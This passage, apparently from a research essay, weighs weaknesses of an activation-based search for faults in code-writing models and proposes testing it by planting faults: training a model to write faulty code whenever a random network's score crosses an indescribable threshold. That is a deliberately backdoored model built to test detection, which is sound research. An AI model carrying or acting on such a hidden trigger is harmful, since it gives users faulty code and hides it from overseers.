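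The procedure could fail at several points. Chess continuations line up move by move, but two repairs may have nothing in common after the first line, so averaging their activations could obscure the plan that matters. A vector might track the length of a repair instead of the reason it fails. The comparison would miss any fault present in both versions of the model. If the programmers learned nothing, the examples might be poor or the concept might be too hard for them to learn. People would have written the hidden tests, so the search could find an unforeseen cause only for a kind of damage that somebody had already thought to test for.

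Another team could measure how often the search misses a fault by planting some. People tend to invent faults that people can describe, so the team could use a small network with random weights to set the trigger, the condition under which the fault appears. They would train the model to write faulty code whenever that network scored a task above some threshold. Nobody could put the trigger into words, but the team could calculate whether it applied to any task and use that to check the search's results. The model might not learn the arbitrary rule, or might store it differently from a fault that arose in ordinary training, so finding planted triggers would not guarantee finding natural ones.
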